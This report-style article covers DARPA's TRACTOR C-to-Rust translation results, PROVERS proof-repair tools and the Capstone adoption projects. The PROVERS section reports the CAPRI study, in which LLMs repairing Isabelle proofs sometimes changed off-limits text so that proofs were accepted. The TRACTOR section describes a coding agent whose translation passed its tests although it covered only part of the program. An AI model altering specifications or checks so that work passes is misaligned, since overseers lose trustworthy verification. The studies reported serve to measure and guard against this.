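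ORBIT is a translator developed outside TRACTOR. Farrukh and colleagues ran it on 13 of the programs that the TRACTOR teams had found hardest, and it passed nine, or 69 percent. The six teams' average on those 13 works out to 49 percent. The comparison favors ORBIT because its developers chose programs on which the teams had done badly and wrote starting tests for it by hand.

A team at the University of Washington has published fuller results for its TRACTOR tool, ACTOR. The tool gives a commercial coding agent a short prompt and leaves the strategy to the agent, then has the agent test the translation against the C original. Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, compare it with c2rust and with LLMs that get a single request:

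| System | Tests passed, of 338 | Without SPHINCS+, of 210 | Unsafe share of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR with the Kiro agent | 325 | 197 | 50% |
| ACTOR with Claude Code | 319 | 203 | 53% |
| ACTOR with Codex (GPT-5.4) | 244 | 200 | 39% |
| c2rust | 204 | 204 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one request | 156 | 156 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, one request | 154 | 154 | 10% |

*The third column is calculated from the published scores.*

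ACTOR's large lead over c2rust comes entirely from SPHINCS+, which counts as 128 tests because developers can build it in 128 configurations. c2rust fails all of them because two functions in the library share a name. On everything else, c2rust, an old rule-based tool, passes slightly more tests than ACTOR. Its output is less safe, but ACTOR's is hardly safe either. Schesch and Ernst attribute ACTOR's unsafe code mainly to the requirement that translated libraries work as drop-in replacements for C ones. On another benchmark without that requirement, 1 percent of ACTOR's code was unsafe.

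On the second battery, Intel's IDEAS fully translated 75 of 80 projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70 with GPT-5.4, using expert-written tests as feedback. The large project, libgit2, was much harder. DARPA's evaluators ran all six teams' tools on it, and according to Schesch and Ernst, only ACTOR's output was close to correct. ACTOR's code also scored highest for quality, at 4.2 out of 5.

Many of the known failures arise from small differences between a C library function and its obvious Rust counterpart, and have little to do with pointers. ORBIT mistranslated one program because C's `pow` function calculates with more digits than the Rust function the LLM chose, and another because C stops printing text at the first zero byte while Rust keeps going. Nine of the 30 causes that Schesch and Ernst list for ACTOR's failures concern such differences in handling input. In several of these cases,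 they think the Rust version behaves better than the original, though the benchmark still counts it as wrong.

### Translations that passed their own checks

A pass rate also depends on how thorough the tests are. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, November 2026) examined all eleven LLM-based translators whose developers had released both the C and the Rust in runnable form. Hassnain ran both versions on newly generated inputs and counted a difference only where the C program had no undefined behaviour.

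All eleven had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, of which 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The developers' own checks had passed 86 of the faulty translations, 81 of them without ever comparing the C and Rust programs on an input that would expose the defect. One translated version of `tail`, a standard tool that prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines when asked for the last three bytes.

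Formal tools did not necessarily help. A translator called VERT used a model checker, which examines every possible input within set limits. But VERT's developers had set up the checker in a way that ended the run before the comparison, so it passed 21 faulty translations.

Hassnain tested 149 of ACTOR's translations and found defects in 36, including 26 that had passed the hidden tests in the laboratory's benchmark. About half the defects involved reading numbers, such as rejecting a number with a space in front of it, which C would accept. These faults are small, but a program that has run for twenty years may well receive such input. The true totals are probably higher, because Hassnain's tests caught 20 to 91 percent of the bugs planted to check them, depending on the system.

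Code can also behave correctly and still be hard to maintain. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (Tadesse, Nitin et al., 2026) compared three translators with human programmers on seven standard command-line tools. The newer translators produced less unsafe code but often introduced new risks of crashes and slow performance. No translator matched the human versions on every measure. For `pwd`, which prints the name of the current folder, the human version has 163 lines and the shortest automatic translation has 1,879.

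### Whether general-purpose LLMs make TRACTOR unnecessary

Anyone can now ask an LLM for a translation, and Wallach himself raises the question of whether DARPA still needs the program. ACTOR's success strengthens the objection, because the tool adds little to a commercial agent beyond a translation prompt of at most 536 words and a longer one for checking the result. Translating and validating the whole benchmark with Kiro cost $93. The models in these tests are no longer the strongest available, so an ordinary agent would probably do better today.

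Wallach replies that translating code is hard, but producing evidence that the translation is equivalent to the original is harder. Old software often lacks good tests, and if the code is the only specification, it is unclear what would count as an equivalent program. Before a team abandons working code for a TRACTOR translation, it will want that evidence.

Hassnain's results support him. So does ORBIT's trial of an unaided coding agent on a 1,212-line program. The agent's version built and passed its tests, although the agent had translated only 64 percent of the functions and 3 percent of the original tests. But this argument justifies only the parts of TRACTOR that produce better evidence, and so far TRACTOR has mostly measured translation. One promising result comes from Intel, which had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries. The tests exercised 91 percent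 of the branches in the median library, at a median cost of about $4. They worked as well as the experts' tests when used as feedback during translation. However, tests can miss errors, and the libraries were small.

Two teams aim to prove their translations correct: Galois, with CLEAR, and a group led by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, with ForCLift. The Wisconsin-led group has a $5 million award for ForCLift, which combines LLMs with formal methods to produce translations whose correctness a machine can verify. In *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, Barrett-Wilt quotes Alvin Cheung, one of the group's leaders, calling the extension of this approach to C and Rust "a complex and unsolved problem".

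These two projects are TRACTOR's closest links to HACMS, which DARPA lists in the same formal-methods portfolio. The HACMS researchers had advised against verifying existing code, whereas TRACTOR starts with existing code. TRACTOR mainly takes from HACMS the use of a safer language, as when the HACMS team rewrote the quadcopter's software in Ivory. Safe Rust is memory-safe on every input if the compiler and any unsafe code it relies on are correct. But the quadcopter team also proved that its software would discard malformed messages and eventually act on valid ones. TRACTOR's benchmark includes nothing equivalent to those proofs, so a translated autopilot could pass every test, never misuse memory and still ignore a valid command.

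## PROVERS and the Capstone projects: making proof usable by ordinary engineers

Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) is the closest of these programs to HACMS. It pays researchers to build proof tools for engineers who have no training in formal methods. DARPA announced it in March 2023, ten months after Fisher became director, with William Martin as program manager. DARPA's *Show Us the Proof* (2023) cites HACMS as evidence that formal methods can secure military systems, but adds that most of the techniques still need experts.

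PROVERS aims to guide ordinary engineers toward designs that are easy to prove and to reduce the work of proof repair, which means updating a proof after the code or specification changes. BAE Systems, a defence company, won a $6 million PROVERS contract in 2024. According to ASDNews' *BAE to Aid Secure DoD Software Development* (2024), current tools fail to scale because engineers must rewrite proofs after every change.

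PROVERS grew out of PEARLS, a smaller project of Martin's that tried using machine learning to write and maintain proofs. It runs for 42 months in three phases. According to DARPA's *PROVERS*, the program includes a red team and a separate research centre that measures the results.

### Designs that are easy to prove

Proof takes less work when engineers can deal with one part of a system at a time, which they could not do with seL4 because its parts were too entangled. Each part needs a contract, which states what it may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Suppose a drone's route planner guarantees that it never requests an altitude above 500 metres, and the autopilot relies only on that guarantee. Engineers can then prove the two separately. If they later rewrite the planner, they must prove again that it keeps its guarantee, but the autopilot's proof still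 holds.

A PROVERS team called INSPECTA, led by Collins Aerospace, builds its tools around such contracts. Darren Cofer, who runs it, also worked on the HACMS aircraft, and two of the team's partners, Proofcraft and UNSW Sydney, employ researchers who verified seL4. In *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, Cofer (2024) describes how an engineer draws a model of the system with its contracts, and a tool from Kansas State University generates the code that connects the parts on seL4. Whenever the engineer submits a change to the model, the tools recheck the contracts and send an email if one fails.

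Proofcraft is trying to reduce the repair work on seL4's own proofs. It proves a result once for any hardware platform that meets certain conditions, and software then checks whether a new platform meets them. Previously an expert had to adapt the proof to the new platform.

Carnegie Mellon University contributes Verus, a tool for checking the Rust code inside each part. Burns explains in *Enabling Developers to Write Provably Correct Software* that Verus converts a program into mathematics and checks whether it obeys its specification for every possible input. Developers write the specification in an extended form of Rust, so they do not have to learn a separate logical language.

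Galois has a similar project for C, called VERSE, in which developers write specifications beside their code in a language called CN. They can first test the code against a specification and attempt the proof later. Galois' *VERSE* contrasts this with older methods, in which a specification was of little use without a finished proof.

### How a tool repairs a proof

In a hypothetical example, a driver copies messages into a network card's buffer, which the card's datasheet lists as 64 bytes. The specification requires that the driver never write past the 64th byte. The code rejects any message longer than 64 bytes, and the proof uses that check to show that the driver meets the specification.

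An engineer now puts a four-byte header in front of each message and lowers the message limit to 60 bytes. The code is still correct, but the old proof fails because every byte of the message lands four places later. A repair tool gives an LLM the new code, the old proof and the proof assistant's report of the step that failed. The LLM's first attempt might reuse the old limit of 64 bytes. The checker would reject it because the header brings the total to 68 bytes, which is too long. A second attempt using the new limit of 60 would bring the total to 64, and the checker would accept it.

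The checker is a small program that tests each step against the rules of logic, so it doesn't matter whether a specialist or an LLM wrote the proof. If the checker is sound, a wrong proposal wastes time and computing but cannot get a false claim accepted. If the engineer had forgotten to lower the limit, no proposal could have succeeded, but that would have looked much the same as an LLM failing to find a proof that exists. Verus and CN rely more on automatic solvers, which save labour but require the user to trust a solver far larger than a proof checker.

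The checker can't catch a wrong specification. If the card's buffer really holds 32 bytes, the checker will accept the same proof and a 60-byte message will still overflow the buffer. This can easily happen with drivers. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warns that datasheets are often incorrect or incomplete. A specification can also be too weak. If it only requires that the driver never write past the end of the buffer, a driver that throws away every message satisfies it.

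An LLM might also get a proof accepted by changing the claim it is supposed to prove. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) tested for unauthorised changes of this general kind. In this work, which was not part of PROVERS, they had LLMs repair twelve failed proofs in Isabelle, the proof assistant behind seL4. Isabelle accepted the results of 144 of 180 runs, but in six of these the LLM had changed text that the developer had placed off limits, which left 138 valid repairs. All six came from set-ups in which the LLM could edit the whole file over several rounds. When it could edit only the proof, it made no unauthorised changes and succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, only slightly fewer than the 31 of 36 in the matching whole-file set-up.

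Real proofs can be much harder than the buffer example. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) describes two reasoning models' attempts at one theorem from seL4. Both recognised where the theorem came from but misused a specialised proof command, and several rounds of error messages did not help. The paper's remedy combines an LLM trained for the task with fixed rules that correct its steps. Stronger models have appeared since the paper came out and may do better unaided.

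### What the PROVERS teams have reported

DARPA appears not to have published overall results from PROVERS, the red team's findings, or any figures on how much repair work the tools save or how well ordinary engineers can use them. Individual teams have reported some results.

The most detailed results come from Collins, in a side project that adds LLMs to the INSPECTA tools. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) used a worked example from a US aviation handbook, the control software of an infant incubator. They first gave the requirements to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without special help. After 33 minutes and 19 million input tokens (the pieces of text an LLM processes), it had not finished one block of contracts.

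The team then wrote "meta-rules", which tell the LLM how to turn typical phrases into contracts. Under one rule, a requirement that an output "shall not be changed" becomes a contract with a variable that stores the previous output. The team kept a rule only if enough of the contracts it produced passed verification. With the rules, the agent took 25 minutes and used 4.9 million input tokens, and the system produced more than 40 contracts from 37 pages of English. In a second experiment, it wrote the application code, repaired about 17 type errors and passed every verification check in under 20 minutes, with a human giving only high-level approval.

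The improvement is large, but the team developed the rules on the same incubator they used as the benchmark. Their recorded demonstrations also used a newer version of the model with the rules than without them. Here the LLM wrote the specification, which is where a mistake does harm. The tools can show that the contracts agree with each other and with the code, but a person still has to compare them with the 37 pages. For this reason, Tahat and colleagues want LLMs to produce models and contracts that people can inspect. They planned to work next on Rust code on seL4 and a drone example.

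INSPECTA's main result on a realistic system dates from September 2025 and did not depend on an LLM. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that the team ran Collins' unmodified mission software for groups of drones on seL4. In simulation, the software completed a surveillance mission with the same flight behaviour as an earlier flight demonstration. Only part of the software ran on seL4, because the kernel's support for multiple processor cores was unfinished. The team also used a development board instead of flight hardware.

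This repeats the HACMS retrofit, except that the unverified partition held a dispensable camera application then and now holds the software that steers the drone. That software sends the autopilot commands for speed and bank angle. seL4 can keep an attacker inside the partition, but it can't detect bad steering commands. The team plans to add firewalls and a monitor for abnormal behaviour, and the drone's safety would depend heavily on them.

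CN has had some success even with existing C code. At the 2026 seL4 Summit, Gus O'Hanley of Galois described verifying an Ethernet driver for a deployed system. A tight budget and schedule had ruled out writing a new one. The proof used simplified stand-ins for calls to seL4 and a device model the team had reconstructed from a datasheet. Galois is a formal-methods company, though, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary engineer could do the same.

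### Fisher's case for using the tools now

While PROVERS was still developing easier tools, Fisher urged defence companies to adopt existing ones at a June 2025 DARPA meeting of more than 300 people from the military, industry and universities. She called formal methods "tried-and-true technology" (Daigle, 2025, *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*). MeriTalk reported that she also argued that they lower costs and make it simpler to get permission to operate a system.

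Her main analogy, in Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack*, was with a house. Defence companies know how to lock their doors and windows, she said, and choose not to. She rejected the argument that no hack had yet done serious damage to national security, because an enemy saving an attack for a war would not give a warning. She conceded that formal methods are "not going to solve all problems". A well-resourced attacker could probably still break in, but it would take longer and give the defenders more time. (Breaking Defense calls her the office's deputy director, but she was its director.)

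The analogy is fair for some of the technology, since a company can choose a memory-safe language for new code, or put seL4 under old code, without proving a whole aircraft correct. But anyone can turn a key, while most engineers could not use proof tools, which is why DARPA was funding PROVERS. Cofer's 2024 slides describe defence contractors that badly need formal methods but struggle to hire specialists and find the tools fragile. He still wrote of barriers to adoption in his July 2026 abstract for *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)*, a CAV 2026 workshop.

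### The Capstone projects and the Accelerator

DARPA responded to slow adoption by sharing the cost of trying the tools on real military systems. Under the Capstone program, which began in 2024 with Stephen Kuhn as manager, DARPA and a military service jointly fund a project of about 24 months. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* says each project will assess how much resilience the tools add, what they cost and how much time and expertise they require. The findings will go into a best-practices guide.

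The Air Force was the first service to name a system, the MQ-9 Reaper drone made by General Atomics. Testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon takes 12 to 18 months, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). The tools build models of the software's behaviour from its existing source code, so engineers can do some of the checking while still writing the upgrade. The Air Force team chose the MQ-9 because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles there. That is sensible for a first attempt, but success on the MQ-9 would be weaker evidence that the tools can handle harder cases.

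Fisher announced the Resilient Software Systems Accelerator at the June 2025 meeting. It gives seed money to toolmakers that work with defence contractors on smaller, 18-month projects. According to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Accelerator*, a red team attacks the system before and after the toolmakers apply their tools. HACMS used the same kind of before-and-after test, which could provide better evidence than a toolmaker's own report.

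Progress since then is hard to see from outside. Fisher expected the Army, Navy and NASA projects to start within a month or two. That September, *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reported that the Army was considering using the tools across a whole line of acquisitions instead of on one platform. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems (RSS) Accelerator* (2025) lists November 2025 as the closing date for Accelerator proposals, so the 18-month projects are unlikely to finish before mid-2027.

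The best official account of 2026 is *Provable Security* (Shull 2026), by Forrest Shull, the Pentagon's principal director for advanced computing and software. Shull dates the Capstones from 2025 to 2028 and says they are collecting data, but gives no results for the MQ-9 or any other system. He reports more than 20 earlier transfers of DARPA's tools to military programs. He also mentions, without figures, a 2025 Pentagon assessment that found benefits for cost, quality and schedule in one product. The guide to best practices and the Pentagon's measures of cost-effectiveness were still to be done. Shull was working on a strategy because the Senate Armed Services Committee had ordered the Pentagon to plan how to move DARPA's formal methods into production.

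### What proof can say about vulnerabilities

DARPA's web page *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, last updated in April 2025, describes HACMS as the "proof of concept" for a portfolio of programs including PROVERS and TRACTOR. In a longer document with the same title, the agency claims that its tools can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities" in nearly all of the military's existing and future systems. Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, went further at the June 2025 meeting, declaring that day the last of the era of cyber-vulnerability.

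DARPA's other statements are weaker. Elsewhere in the long document, the agency says formal methods eliminate "virtually all" exploitable vulnerabilities. Mills and colleagues, who work at or with DARPA, cite the agency's estimate that formal methods eliminate 80 to 90 percent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, but they don't explain how it arrived at that number. They add that formal methods are "not a silver bullet".

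No proof can support the strongest wording, because a proof needs a stated property, such as "no write past the end of this buffer", and nobody can state in advance every property an attacker might exploit. Even for seL4, researchers at UNSW Sydney are still trying to prove that it prevents timing attacks, in which one program learns another's secrets from how long operations take. Proofs of a system's parts also don't automatically make the whole system secure, as Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta pointed out in a keynote at the 2026 seL4 Summit.

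The claim about existing systems also fits poorly with a footnote in DARPA's long document, where the agency attributes the progress of formal methods partly to researchers' decision to stop verifying existing code. Tools for older code can find errors, check inputs or isolate a component, but this is less than proving that the code has no vulnerabilities.

Shull's proposal for military contracts is more careful. It has five levels of assurance, so a program can start cheaply and pay for more only where it needs to:

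| Level | What the contractor delivers |
|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically |
| 2 | A description of every valid input at each interface |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety |
| 4 | Models of the system and proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | A full specification of what the software should do, with proofs of security against defined threats |

Even the fifth level covers only threats that someone has defined. Fisher's claim that attacks become much harder is far more consistent with these limits than the portfolio document is. Overstatement may also hurt adoption. Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of the seL4 company Kry10, lists "a history of over-promising" among the obstacles the field has created for itself.

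### Assurance for AI itself

All this work concerns conventional software, some of it written by AI. I2O also funded research on whether AI components can be trusted. Its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) program combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning to make military systems safer. Another program, SABER, sends red teams to attack AI-equipped military systems. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records an award to BAE Systems in February 2026.

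Interest in both subjects outlasted Fisher's term. In May 2026, DARPA restored an older name for I2O, the Information Processing Techniques Office, under its new director, Patrick Lincoln (DARPA, 2026). The following month, in DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), the office called formal methods its preferred way to make software resilient and asked for research on reducing the risk that machines act against human interests.

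Fisher now oversees research on AI assurance at ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI program tries to use formal methods to give people more confidence in AI-based systems. In *100 days in* (2026), an interview ARIA published that May, she called formal methods "the epitome of trust" in some ways but "really hard to work with". She had been less cautious eleven months earlier, when she told defence companies they were "ready for widespread adoption", though she was then promoting existing tools rather than explaining a research program. She also predicted in the interview that AI would advance science fastest in fields where researchers can tell immediately whether an answer is right, including computer science and mathematics. She did not mention proof repair, but a proof checker provides that kind of feedback.
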